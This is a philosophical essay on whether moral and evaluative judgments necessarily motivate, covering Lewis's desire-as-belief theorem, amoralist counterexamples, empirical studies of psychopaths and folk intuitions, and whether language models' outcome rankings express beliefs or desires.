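
| Claim given up or weakened | Who | What they hold instead |
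|---|---|---|
| Evaluative judgments are beliefs | Blackburn, Gibbard | They express attitudes that already motivate, as desires do |
| They necessarily motivate | Brink | They motivate only people who have a suitable further desire |
| Beliefs alone can't motivate | McDowell, Dancy | Some beliefs, or ways of seeing a situation, can motivate by themselves |
| None given up, but necessity weakened | Smith | They necessarily motivate people who are practically rational |

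Each of these solutions raises a problem. Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have to explain why people argue about moral judgments, draw inferences from them and call them true, as they do with beliefs. Brink has to explain why motivation follows judgment as reliably as it does. McDowell and Jonathan Dancy have to explain how a state that represents the world can also motivate someone to change it.

Smith tries to avoid these problems with conditional internalism. He takes Omar's judgment to be a belief about reasons, and thinks that a rational person who has this belief will acquire the desire to go. The belief is still distinct from the desire, since an irrational Omar could have one without the other. Years after his book, Smith was still convinced that a solution of this kind is right. But his account lets a rational person's belief bring about a desire without any earlier desire behind it.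 That is compatible with the claim that beliefs and desires are distinct, but not with Sinhababu's stronger theory. Someone who holds the stronger theory will say that Smith has solved the problem by giving up part of Humeanism.

The three claims are also consistent if the necessity comes only from how we classify beliefs, as Tresan's comparison with planets suggests. Omar could then have had the same belief without the desire, as Humeans require, but we wouldn't have called it a moral judgment. The claims conflict only if the belief itself is necessarily connected with motivation.

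### Could one state be both?

Some anti-Humeans suggest that an evaluative judgment is a single state that is both a belief and a desire. J. E. J. Altham called such states "besires". The equivalent in a language model would be one internal state that both evaluates outcomes and drives choices.

Margaret Little argues that a state can have both directions of fit because the two directions can concern different propositions. She is responding to the worry that such a state would be incoherent, since it would have to both give way and persist when the world differs from it. For example, Omar's state may be both a belief that his carpet ought to be dry and a desire that it be dry. When he steps in a puddle and learns that the carpet is wet, his desire is unsatisfied, but the wetness is no evidence against his belief, because the carpet can be wet even if it ought to be dry.

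Smith instead objects that a person can always lose one half of a supposed besire and keep the other. His main example is a father who becomes depressed and no longer wants to play with his children, but still judges that he ought to. Smith argues that if the belief remains after the desire has gone, they were two separate states all along.

McDowell would deny that the belief stays exactly the same. In his view, a person of good character sees her children's need for attention in a way that already moves her, so the depressed father, who isn't moved, may use the same words as before but no longer have the same understanding. This is hard to refute, but it is also hard to say what he has stopped understanding, since he may still describe his children's needs correctly, defend his opinion of what he owes them, and feel guilty for not acting on it.

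A better reply to Smith's objection is that the father's judgment may have been one state that did two jobs and can now do only one of them. Similarly, a sofa bed whose hinge jams becomes only a sofa, but this doesn't show that it used to be two pieces of furniture. The reply defends besires but not simple internalism, because it allows the judgment to continue without motivating him. Dancy accepts something like this. He thinks some beliefs can motivate on their own but don't always do so.

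Depression may not be a clear case of judgment without desire either. In *Desiring, Valuing, and Believing Good* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that it takes "an unusual psychological wedge" to separate believing that something would be good from desiring it. He doubts that anyone could be a textbook case of both having the belief and lacking the desire. A depressed father who cries because he can't bring himself to play with his children seems to have lost only part of the desire.

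### Lewis's theorem

Lewis tried to refute one kind of anti-Humeanism mathematically, in "Desire as Belief" and a sequel of 1996. His target is the idea that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes that it would be good. Let C(A) be her credence in a proposition A, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Let V(A) be how desirable she finds A, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. Let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A would be good. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every A, and for every rational person whatever her credences,

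V(A) = C(Å).

To keep things simple, Lewis starts with only two levels of goodness, so that A either is good or isn't.

The proof uses the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey. In that theory, the desirability of A is an average over the different ways in which A might come true, S1, S2 and so on, weighted by how likely each of them is if A is true:

V(A) = Σ V(A and Si) × C(Si | A).

The theory also includes conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. Someone who learns E should set her new credence in any proposition X to her old credence in X given E, which is C(X and E) / C(E).

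Suppose Nadia's town council may build a bridge. Let A be "The council will build the bridge" and Å be "It would be good for the council to build it." Nadia's credence in A is 0.5 and her credence in Å is 0.6. If the desire-as-belief thesis is true, the desirability of the bridge for her is also 0.6. Now suppose she learns that the council will build it. The average that gives V(A) already assumed that A is true, so learning A doesn't change it. The thesis must still hold after she learns A, when her credence in Å is C(Å | A). Therefore

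C(Å | A) = V(A) = C(Å).

In other words, A and Å must be probabilistically independent. Nadia can't treat the council's decision as evidence about whether the bridge would be good.

Her credences may well satisfy this condition at first. If A and Å are independent, her credence that both are true is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the other possibilities follow in the same way. Then a friend who knows the council tells her, "They would never turn down a bad bridge." This rules out just one possibility, that the bridge would not be good and the council won't build it. Nadia has learned "A or Å", which had a probability of 0.8. She divides each of the remaining credences by 0.8:

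| Possibility | Before the remark | After the remark |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds, and it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The council builds, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| The council doesn't build, and it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| The council doesn't build, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

Her credence that the bridge would be good is now 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75. But the remark didn't rule out any possibilities in which the council builds the bridge, so their relative likelihoods haven't changed. Given that the council builds it, the probability that this is good is still 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. The desirability of the bridge therefore stays at 0.6, but the thesis now requires it to be 0.75. Since Nadia has done nothing irrational, Lewis concludes that we should give up the thesis and keep the rule for learning.

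Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that requiring desire and belief to be only nearly equal or proportional doesn't help, because other changes of credence can drive them much further apart in either direction. In 1988, Lewis proved the same conclusion with more complicated algebra for people who become more or less confident without becoming certain of anything.

### Ways around the proof

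In 1989 Huw Price proposed replacing Nadia's credence in Å with her credence in Å given A, so that V(A) = C(Å | A). This value is 0.6 both before and after the friend's remark, so the example does not refute Price's version. His version is also plausible in itself, because how much Nadia should want the bridge depends on how good it is likely to be if the council builds it.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs Lewis as answering that Price's formula amounts to V(A) = C(G | A), where G is the single proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational people who start with the same credences and have the same evidence would then all desire the same things. Lewis thought this was a consistent kind of anti-Humeanism but not the kind he was discussing. Campbell replies that G may be a different proposition for each person, so people with the same beliefs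 could still differ in what they want. This makes Price's formula less demanding, but also makes it less clear that G is about goodness. If Nadia's G is the proposition that things go as she wants, Humeans have no reason to object.

Campbell also claims that Lewis's original argument is unsound. He argues that if the desire-as-belief thesis is true, Nadia's credence in Å must always equal her credence that something good happens given A, so A and Å must be independent. But Lewis is trying to show that the thesis has consequences that can't all be true. If Å is a fixed proposition, the friend's remark raises Nadia's credence in it to 0.75, whatever else the thesis implies, so Campbell has found another condition that a fixed Å can't meet.

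Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggests that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. She assigns a degree of goodness to each complete way things might turn out and averages over them, using the same weights as Jeffrey. This has the form of Jeffrey's own formula, so it is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it. His proposal doesn't decide between them, because Humeans can say that the numbers measure how much the person wants each outcome, while anti-Humeans can say that they measure how good she believes it to be. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, adds that anti-Humeans usually want more than this, since they think that a belief about a particular act, such as the belief that giving this money to charity is good, can move someone. Nissan-Rozen (2015),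 in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, also shows that Broome's proposal can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

One could also deny that learning A leaves its desirability unchanged, or restrict what people can learn. *Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) separates plain facts from facts about value, and shows that the desire-as-belief thesis can hold both before and after a person learns something if she learns only plain facts and her credences about the two kinds of fact are independent. The friend's remark is not a plain fact, because it connects what the council will do with whether the bridge would be good.

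This construction is consistent, but it covers few ordinary desires. Whether the bridge would be good depends on traffic and cost, so a report about the price of steel should change Nadia's credence in Å. Bradley and List consider the thesis most defensible for complete descriptions of the plain facts. For propositions that mix facts with values, they argue that desirability may well change when someone learns that A is true. In their example, an athlete who is good at the high jump but slow at sprinting hopes that the high jump counts for more in a decathlon. If he learns that he will sprint well, he may hope that sprinting counts for more.

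Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, go further and argue that Lewis's assumption contradicts Jeffrey's theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), a preprint of their paper, explains that Jeffrey's V is usually taken to measure how welcome some news would be. Once Nadia is certain that the council will build the bridge, hearing it again isn't news, so the bridge's desirability on this scale should fall to the neutral point. Lewis's assumption is more plausible if V measures how good she thinks the bridge would be, which needn't change when she learns that it will be built. But the simple thesis fails on either understanding, because Bradley and Stefánsson separately refute, without Lewis's assumption, every version that allows only two levels of goodness. They defend versions with more levels, provided that the content of "A is good" isn't fixed.

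In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek strengthen Lewis's result and then suggest several ways to escape it. One is to measure desire with causal decision theory, which considers what A would bring about rather than what A is evidence for. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing its needle down wouldn't make it rain. On the causal measure, learning A can change the desirability of A, so Lewis's proof fails. But Williams constructs a new proof for people who know the objective chances, and derives the same contradiction, now between chances. He finds one version of causal decision theory in which the argument can't be stated, but rejects that version on other grounds.

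Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation applies only to extremely idealized agents. Few people do update their credences as exactly as Nadia does. But anti-Humeans who claim that desires match evaluative beliefs in a fully rational person can't make this objection, because such a person is also an idealization.

Hájek and Pettit propose, more generally, that Å can change with the state of mind of the person considering it. Suppose Nadia means that she approves of the bridge when she calls it good. The friend's remark may then change which proposition her sentence expresses, and her credence in the new proposition may be 0.6. Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, one can find some proposition that the person believes to the same degree, but this doesn't make it a proposition about what is good. The proposal also makes disagreement harder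 to explain. If Nadia says "The bridge is good" and means that she approves of it, her neighbor doesn't contradict her by saying that it isn't. Hájek and Pettit answer that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in approval suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

Their proposal is more convincing for the word "right". Many philosophers think that the right act is the one with the highest expected goodness given the agent's credences. A doctor who chooses the treatment most likely to work, given what she knows, does the right thing even if the patient has an allergy that nobody could have discovered. On this view, which act is right changes with her credences. Her degree of belief that an act is right could therefore always match her desire to do it, while what is good remains the same for everyone.

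### What the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out the desire-as-belief thesis, which says that a rational person's desire for an outcome always equals her credence in some fixed proposition about that outcome. This thesis is only one form of anti-Humeanism, and Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it isn't distinctively anti-Humean. It concerns what rationality requires, and a Humean can accept that a rational person's desires should match her evaluative beliefs, as long as irrational people can have the beliefs without the desires. Smith explicitly says that Humeans need not deny such requirements.

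Simple internalism also survives, because it includes no equation between credence and desire. It requires only that someone who judges that the bridge would be good has some motivation in its favor. Nadia could meet this requirement both before and after the friend's remark, even though her credence and desire no longer match afterward.

The theorem also doesn't refute the idea that to want something is to have a certain belief, if the strength of the desire doesn't have to match the degree of belief. (John Collins has derived a similar conflict without degrees, but only with further assumptions about how people revise their beliefs.) Lloyd Humberstone discussed this idea in "Wanting as Believing" (1987), and the main difficulty he raises is finding the right belief. Wanting something can't be believing that it is morally good, because people want many things they don't think are morally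 good. It also can't be believing that one will be happy if it happens, because a dying man may want his children to do well after his death, though he doesn't expect to be there to enjoy it. These objections are to particular proposals and don't rule out a better one.

Lewis's example also matters for comparing a model's statements with its choices. A researcher could ask a model how probable it is that a bridge would be good, and separately fit a utility to its choices between the bridge and other outcomes. If she then tells the model that the council never turns down a bad bridge, the stated probability should rise and the utility should stay the same. A perfectly rational agent whose desires depended entirely on her beliefs about value could show the same gap between the two, so the gap would not show that the model's evaluations and preferences are separate.

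## How do externalists explain motivation, and do their counterexamples hold?

Externalists hold that moral judgments don't supply their own motivation, so they have to identify another source that is common enough to explain why complete indifference is rare.

David Brink, in "Externalist Moral Realism" (1986) and *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), attributes moral motivation to human psychology. If sympathy is as deep and widespread as Hume believed, almost everyone has some desire to help other people, and therefore to do much of what morality requires. Moral motivation would then be common and predictable, though a few people might lack it and everyone would sometimes want other things more. Brink thinks this matches ordinary moral life.

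Sympathy can't be the whole explanation. If a tax inspector decides that she ought to report her own brother's fraud, sympathy probably makes her want to protect him. In "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (1999), Sigrún Svavarsdóttir proposes a more flexible motive, which she calls the desire to be moral. It is a desire for whatever is right or good, under that description. This desire gives the inspector some motivation to report her brother when she concludes that she ought to, and a motive to keep quiet if she later decides that reporting him would be wrong. For a ranking of outcomes, the corresponding motive would be a desire for whichever outcome is better.

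Skorupski (2001) agrees that moral judgments don't necessarily motivate, but doubts that this desire has to be present whenever they do. He imagines a driver who is low on fuel and thinks that he should stop at the next service station. The driver might pull in, or he might drive past and curse, perhaps because he has been at the wheel too long. Skorupski thinks it would be silly to explain driving past by saying that he lacked a desire to do what he had most reason to do. In a reply to her critics, Svavarsdóttir (2001) accepts this point, both for the driver and for severe depression. She thinks that a missing desire is the best explanation only when people differ in a whole pattern of conduct, thought and emotion, and she calls her view a working hypothesis. Skorupski rejects both internalism and the Humean theory, since he thinks that moral judgments often motivate people by themselves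 but don't have to.

### Patrick and Virginia

The standard counterexample to internalism is the amoralist, who sincerely judges that an act is right but isn't at all motivated to do it. Brink thinks we should take the amoralist seriously because someone can know what morality requires and still reasonably ask why he should care. If internalism were true, anyone who really knew what morality requires would already care a little, and the question would make much less sense.

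Svavarsdóttir's amoralist is called Patrick. His acquaintance Virginia has risked her social position to help victims of political persecution, and she tries to persuade him to help too. Patrick agrees that he ought to help but says he couldn't care less. He is honest, strong-willed and competent at moral reasoning, but his moral opinions never seem to affect what he does. Svavarsdóttir aims the example at a version of internalism that already makes an exception for people whose motivation is generally disordered, and Patrick has no such disorder.

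Internalists can't accept this description. They have to say that Patrick has a motive too weak for anyone to notice, or that he doesn't really believe he ought to help. Svavarsdóttir finds both explanations less plausible than her own, but her argument doesn't depend on that. As Wallace (2001) reconstructs it, the argument relies on a general rule about evidence, that anyone who excludes a hypothesis that isn't obviously false must justify excluding it. Internalists exclude her hypothesis that Patrick has the belief but lacks the desire to be moral, so the burden of proof is on them. They can't meet it by saying that motivation is part of the correct analysis of moral concepts if they use internalism to decide which analysis is correct.

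This doesn't show that internalism is false. It could still follow from the best theory of moral judgment, but philosophers couldn't use it beforehand to reject theories that conflict with it. *Svavarsdóttir's Burden* argues that both sides have an equal burden once we separate the conceptual and empirical parts of their explanations. That seems fair, because externalists also make a claim about the concept of moral judgment when they say that it allows for Patrick, and describing his behavior doesn't establish it.

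Johnson (2001) thinks Virginia is a bigger problem for externalists than Patrick is for internalists. Virginia can see that Patrick has no desire to be moral, but it still seems reasonable for her to keep telling him about the cruelty and injustice that the victims face. Johnson argues that this makes sense only if Virginia thinks moral considerations can motivate by themselves. Svavarsdóttir answers that many people do give up on men like Patrick, and that those who persist may hope he will respond emotionally to the details. Her answer is convincing, because a description of a beating can make someone feel pity even if he has no interest in whether beatings are wrong.

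Wallace believes that morality and motivation are closely connected, but he accepts that someone like Patrick could exist and considers two versions of him. Patrick might think that his duty gives him a strong reason to help but still have no motivation, perhaps because he is depressed, in which case he would be irrational by his own standards. Or he might be a cynic who thinks that duties give him no reason to do anything. This would make him consistent, even if he is mistaken about reasons. Wallace thinks Svavarsdóttir is describing the cynic.

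Skorupski is less sure that the cynic understands what he is saying. It is reasonable to blame someone for neglecting a duty, but not for doing what he had most reason to do. So if Patrick admits that he neglected a duty but denies that he had most reason to help, one can wonder whether he understands blame, and therefore whether he fully understands duty.

### The listless agent

Alfred Mele described a different kind of case in 1996. A woman has looked after her sick uncle for years because she believed that she ought to. After losing her husband and children in a plane crash, she is so depressed that she has no motivation to help him, although it seems that she could still believe she ought to. Mele calls this condition listlessness.

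The woman's judgment used to motivate her, so there is little doubt that she understood it. This makes her a better counterexample to simple internalism than Patrick. A determined internalist could still insist that she has some weak motive, because she would press a button if that were enough to make her uncle comfortable. Conditional internalists can treat her as an exception, because the depression has also taken away her other motives. Externalists need somebody like Patrick to refute the conditional version.

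### "Good" in inverted commas

R. M. Hare suggested that people sometimes use moral words in inverted commas. An atheist can say that a shrine is "holy" and mean only that believers consider it holy. If Patrick uses "ought" in this way, he is reporting what other people think he should do. He isn't making a moral judgment, so internalists don't expect him to have any motivation. (A language model that picks the outcome a typical Reddit user would pick may be doing something similar.)

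Some people probably do talk like this, but the reply works only if every apparent amoralist does. Brink insists that we can imagine someone who takes a demand to be truly moral, not just conventional, and doesn't care about it. Suppose everyone else in Patrick's town thinks that nobody owes the victims anything. Patrick argues that they are wrong, but still won't help. He can't be reporting his neighbors' opinion, because he rejects it. Svavarsdóttir adds that the inverted-commas reading is not the natural way to understand a moral cynic, so internalists need independent grounds for it.

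Michael Smith has a better reply. He describes a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that lets her sort objects by color as reliably as anyone else. She isn't repeating other people's opinions and can even correct them, but we may doubt that she has the same concept of red as people who can see. Likewise, Patrick might sort acts correctly without judging them to be right or wrong. The comparison makes it plausible that moral judgment requires more than correct sorting, but it doesn't show that motivation is the missing part. Externalists can also agree about the blind woman while denying that Patrick is like her.

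### Is it a fetish to want to do what is right?

The desire to be moral is the motive that Smith, in his argument from changes of mind, called a fetish.

One answer to Smith is that a good person can want to do whatever turns out to be right and also care directly about other things. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* makes this point about justice, though it allows that there may be something problematic about that desire. Svavarsdóttir sees nothing wrong with it, and adds that someone who starts out with it may come to care about honesty or fairness for its own sake. So externalists needn't say that a good father comforts his daughter only because it is right. But Smith was asking about people who have just changed their minds, who may not have had time to develop a new direct concern.

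Hallvard Lillehammer replied in 1997 that a desire to do right is sometimes what we would expect of a good person. In one of his examples, a father learns that his son is a murderer and will be executed if he tells the police. If the father tells them because it is right, his motive is not a fetish, and we would hardly admire him more for spontaneously wanting to turn in his son. People who have just changed their minds can face a milder version of his conflict. If Jones no longer thinks abortion is wrong, but all her friends are still protesting at the clinic, a desire to do right is a respectable motive for staying home.

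David Copp suggested that the good person may not need this desire, because she may simply be disposed to want, for its own sake, whatever she comes to believe is right. If this disposition is a contingent part of her character, externalists can explain why her motivation follows her judgments without making rightness one of her goals. The proposal conflicts with Sinhababu's stronger Humean theory, because her new desire doesn't come from an earlier one.

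James Dreier proposed in 2000 that good people have a desire about their own desires, namely to care directly about whatever is right. Similarly, a man who marries a widow might want to love her son for the boy's own sake. If he succeeds, his love won't be a means to some further goal, even though he acquired it because he wanted to. But he may need years to come to love the boy, while people often change what they do within minutes of changing their minds about what is right.

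Dreier's proposal is therefore incomplete, but Lillehammer and Copp each give externalists an adequate answer. Either answer is enough to block Smith's argument, which requires every externalist explanation to fail.

Wallace raises a different worry about fetishism, which is that in Svavarsdóttir's account some people just happen to want to be moral, as some people happen to like clams, and nothing explains why anyone should want to be. Svavarsdóttir replies that a desire can be contingent and still be one that people ought to have. Similarly, someone who believes that the shop is closed on Tuesdays and that today is Tuesday may fail to conclude that it is closed today, though he ought to. She is trying to explain what moves people, and she leaves open whether morality deserves their concern.

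### Patients and psychopaths

Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, are real counterexamples to internalism. These patients can have normal intelligence but make terrible decisions and behave badly towards others, a condition known as acquired sociopathy. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012), they typically score high on Lawrence Kohlberg's tests of moral reasoning, which ask what people in hypothetical dilemmas should do. However, moral stimuli produce little change in their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that reflects emotional arousal. This finding and the patients' own reports suggest that they make moral judgments without the corresponding motivation.

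The physiological evidence is indirect, because someone can be motivated without being aroused. A nurse who calmly changes a dressing wants to help her patient even if her palms are dry. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine raised the more serious objection that internalism is about people's judgments of what they themselves ought to do in an actual situation. In their view, reasoning well about hypothetical dilemmas doesn't show that the patients make such judgments.

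Vigani (2016) argues in *Moral Judgments and Motivation* that only "here and now" judgments necessarily motivate. For example, a student in an ethics class may conclude that it would be right to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but we shouldn't expect her conclusion to motivate her, because she doesn't face that choice. A patient could recommend honesty to a character in a story but, when a cashier gives him too much change, never form the judgment that he ought to return it. The distinction between hypothetical and "here and now" judgments also matters for outcome rankings, because most of the choices in them are hypothetical.

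Michael Cholbi went further and denied that the patients have moral beliefs. He argued that their own reports aren't enough evidence, partly because their injuries may impair their understanding of their own minds. Roskies replied in 2006 that we can't make sense of their behavior without attributing moral beliefs to them, and that Cholbi had given no good reason to distrust their reports. She is probably right that patients injured as adults keep many of their moral beliefs. But like Mele's depressed woman, they are at best counterexamples to simple internalism, since few conditional internalists would call them psychologically normal.

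Psychopaths seem closer to Patrick, because many of them have apparently never cared about right and wrong. In 1995 James Blair told ten psychopaths and ten other offenders stories about children who broke moral rules, for example by hitting someone, or conventional rules, for example by talking in class. Most people say hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. The psychopaths largely failed to make this distinction, which suggested that they don't understand what moral wrongness is.

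In a larger 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, which made it harder to look good by condemning everything. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they distinguished moral from conventional wrongs. This casts doubt on the conclusion that psychopaths can't tell what is morally wrong. But a prisoner could pass the test by using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, and neither experiment measured how motivated the offenders were to avoid what they called wrong.

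### What other people say about amoralists

Philosophers who have long defended a theory may not be the best judges of whether Patrick is possible, so some researchers have asked other people. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and 85% answered that John really understands that it is wrong. In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (2014), Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues repeated the study word for word with 93 people online, and only 48% gave this answer. They also point out that John may be slightly reluctant to hurt people, which simple internalism would count as motivation.

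In their own story, Anna is choosing between two identical phones at the same price. If she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it is a typical example of what she classifies as "morally wrong", but she has not even the slightest desire to take it. She has nothing to gain from the other phone, so selfishness can't be outweighing a weak moral motive. The researchers varied the explanation for her indifference and, for comparison, included a version in which she prefers the other phone, struggles with herself and feels guilty afterward. Each group of 33 to 88 people answered one question about whether Anna understands, believes or herself thinks that her choice is wrong.

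| Anna's situation | Understands | Believes | Herself thinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels torn but takes the phone she prefers | 85% | 80% | not asked |
| A personal crisis has left her listless | 81% | 70% | not asked |
| She lacks empathy, like a psychopath | 76% | 46% | 49% |
| The story gives no explanation | 55% | 36% | not asked |
| She only follows how most people use moral words | 51% | 45% | 20% |

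Most people said that the listless Anna believes her choice is wrong, which fits conditional internalism better than the simple version. They were almost evenly divided about the Anna who lacks empathy. Björnsson and colleagues think even this split overstates the support for externalism, because just as many people attributed the belief to the Anna who only follows other people's usage. They conclude that a majority probably have an internalist conception of moral belief.

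They acknowledge that this conclusion is tentative. Some differences between the groups are not statistically significant, including the one between 46% and 36%. The wording may also have influenced the answers. Every version says that Anna "classifies" acts using expressions such as "morally wrong", in quotation marks, so readers may have suspected from the start that she wasn't expressing her own opinion.

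Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund got a more externalist result in 2013. They described an unmotivated Anna and asked whether it could be the case that she thinks she is morally required to give money to the starving. In most of their scenarios, a majority said yes. Björnsson and colleagues object that the scenarios leave room for Anna to have some motivation. They add that "could" may mean only "for all we know", which is not the kind of possibility internalists deny.

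### Thick and thin belief

Buckwalter and Turri, in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, think that such results conflict because "belief" has two ordinary senses. A thin belief is just information that a person stores and takes to be true. A thick belief also involves something more, such as emotional endorsement, a willingness to assert it, or a tendency to act on it. In an earlier study, participants read about Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the center of the universe. She still accepts this, but answers "true" when a physics exam asks whether the earth revolves around the sun. Nearly half of the participants said that she knows the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. She seems to have stored the information without endorsing it.

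To test the idea on moral judgments, Buckwalter and Turri wrote about Michael, a sandwich maker who used to be honest. He remembers all the reasons for honesty but has lost any motivation to be honest, and he lies about his overtime. When asked whether Michael believes he ought to tell the truth, 17% of participants said yes, compared with 76% when asked whether he thinks so "at least on some level". In another story, a politician who once fought poverty no longer helps the poor, even when he could do so with almost no sacrifice. For him, 46% said he believes he ought to help, and 69% said he thinks so on some level. Almost nobody attributed either kind of belief to a politician who had only ever served the rich, so the words "on some level" don't lead people to say yes about everyone.

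Buckwalter and Turri conclude that internalism is true of thick belief and externalism of thin belief, and that the philosophical dispute is merely verbal. Their results don't support the claim about thick belief very well. When Connie, a copy editor, lost all motivation to correct comma splices, 65% of participants still said that she believes she ought to correct them. The figure was 60% for a less extreme version of the jaded politician. Buckwalter and Turri suggest that the politician may already have done his share for the poor, since nobody has to help on every occasion. But Connie's past corrections don't excuse her from correcting the next manuscript. It also isn't clear that the verb makes the difference, because in the study by Björnsson and colleagues, almost equal numbers said that the version of Anna who lacks empathy "believes" and "herself thinks" that her choice is wrong.

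Even if there are two kinds of belief, philosophers can still disagree about which one is a moral judgment. Brink could say that Michael's thin belief is a complete moral judgment and that he now lacks a desire. Allan Gibbard could say that Michael has kept some information about honesty but lost the judgment.

### Failures of judgment and failures of motivation

The same disagreement arises for every human case. Externalists say that Patrick, the brain-damaged patients and the psychopaths make moral judgments but lack the motivation to act on them. Internalists can say that Patrick is only reporting what others think, that the patients never reach a conclusion about what they themselves should do, and that the psychopaths sort acts without judging them. When someone is motivated, externalists can likewise always attribute the motivation to a desire to be moral.

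More examples of indifferent people won't resolve the dispute as long as each side decides what counts as a judgment after seeing whether the person was moved. A fair test would need a standard for moral judgment that doesn't mention motivation and both sides accept in advance. The sorting task that Aharoni and colleagues used meets the first condition, but an internalist convinced by Smith's comparison with the blind woman won't accept that passing it is enough to show moral judgment.

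Researchers can still find out whether a person's indifference is limited to morality. If Patrick's moral opinions don't motivate him but his opinions about food, money and his friends do, depression can't explain the difference. If he also ignores his own conclusions about which restaurant is better, the problem is probably more general, and conditional internalists can treat him as they treat Mele's listless woman.

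## Does a model's ranking express a judgment, a desire or neither?

Internalism and externalism are both about what happens when somebody makes an evaluative judgment, so a model's ranking bears on them only if it expresses a judgment. A restaurant guide ranks restaurants without being motivated to eat at any of them, but it isn't an example of judgment without motivation, because the opinions in it belong to the inspectors who wrote it. If a model's ranking is like the guide's, a model that ranks saving 1,000 people above saving a museum but works no harder to save the people is not a counterexample to either view. If the ranking instead expresses a desire, a gap between ranking and conduct doesn't count against either view.

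### Attitudes as explanations of behavior

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have beliefs and desires. Interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, is one of the views most favorable to the idea that models have them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defines it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. The system need not be conscious or work in any particular way internally. A version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, quoted in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), also requires that the hypothesis treat the system as rational.

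Lederman and Mahowald hold that a good explanation is accurate, easy to use, and powerful, meaning that it makes predictions for many circumstances we can specify in advance. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but not powerful, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. If we know that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup, refuse a fourth one, and probably want coffee again tomorrow. People can be wrong about which explanations are good. Even if ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, fooled somebody for an hour, we would predict its mistakes better by assuming that it looks up its replies in a table than by assuming that it wants something.

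Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists already have a case for attitudes in language models. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The full explanation involves the training text and a huge number of internal weights, and nobody can use it to predict the next answer. But we can predict most of the answers by assuming the model believes that Lu is a professor of French history. Even if the model invents a detail, such as that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu constantly contradicted each other, there would be no belief to ascribe.

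Smolin and Wilder tested the idea by giving models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who may have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, they requested 16 outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions, such as whether to test the patient. They assumed that all 16 outputs depended on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They then checked whether a number inferred from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions, and whether one inferred from the decisions predicted the probabilities. For highly capable models, both did, with a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering. Less capable models scored much lower. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

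This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had beliefs about kidneys and werewolves. It is weaker evidence about desires, because many of the prompts also gave the model a goal, for example by stating how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to test a healthy one. In those cases the model supplied only the belief.

An interpretationist can treat an outcome ranking the same way. A single scale predicts a model's choices between pairs of outcomes very well. But a desire to save the 1,000 people should also predict what the model does when it can help save them, and a belief that saving them is better should at least predict what it recommends and how it argues. If the scale predicts only whether the model will answer A or B, ascribing either attitude to the model is accurate but has almost no power.

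### Representing the world and acting in it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. Their main example of representation is a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves, without any description of the board. A second program used the model's internal activity to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

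Results like this help answer arguments that explain away the appearance of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing physics may be an efficient way to predict the words of a physics textbook, so a model could form such representations even if, as critics say, engineers trained it only to predict the next word. The Othello model played equally well in a part of the game that researchers had left out of its training, which counts against the critics' claim that models have memorized their answers.

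The replies are less convincing for values. A model could represent what people think is good without any view of its own, just as an anthropologist can know which foods a community considers unclean and still eat them.

Beliefs and desires also require more than representation. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker, who defined each in terms of the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Even philosophers who think of beliefs as internal representations, such as Jerry Fodor, require them to play the right role in producing behavior. So if researchers found a state inside a model that encodes "the people rank above the museum", they would still have to show how that state affects the model's behavior.

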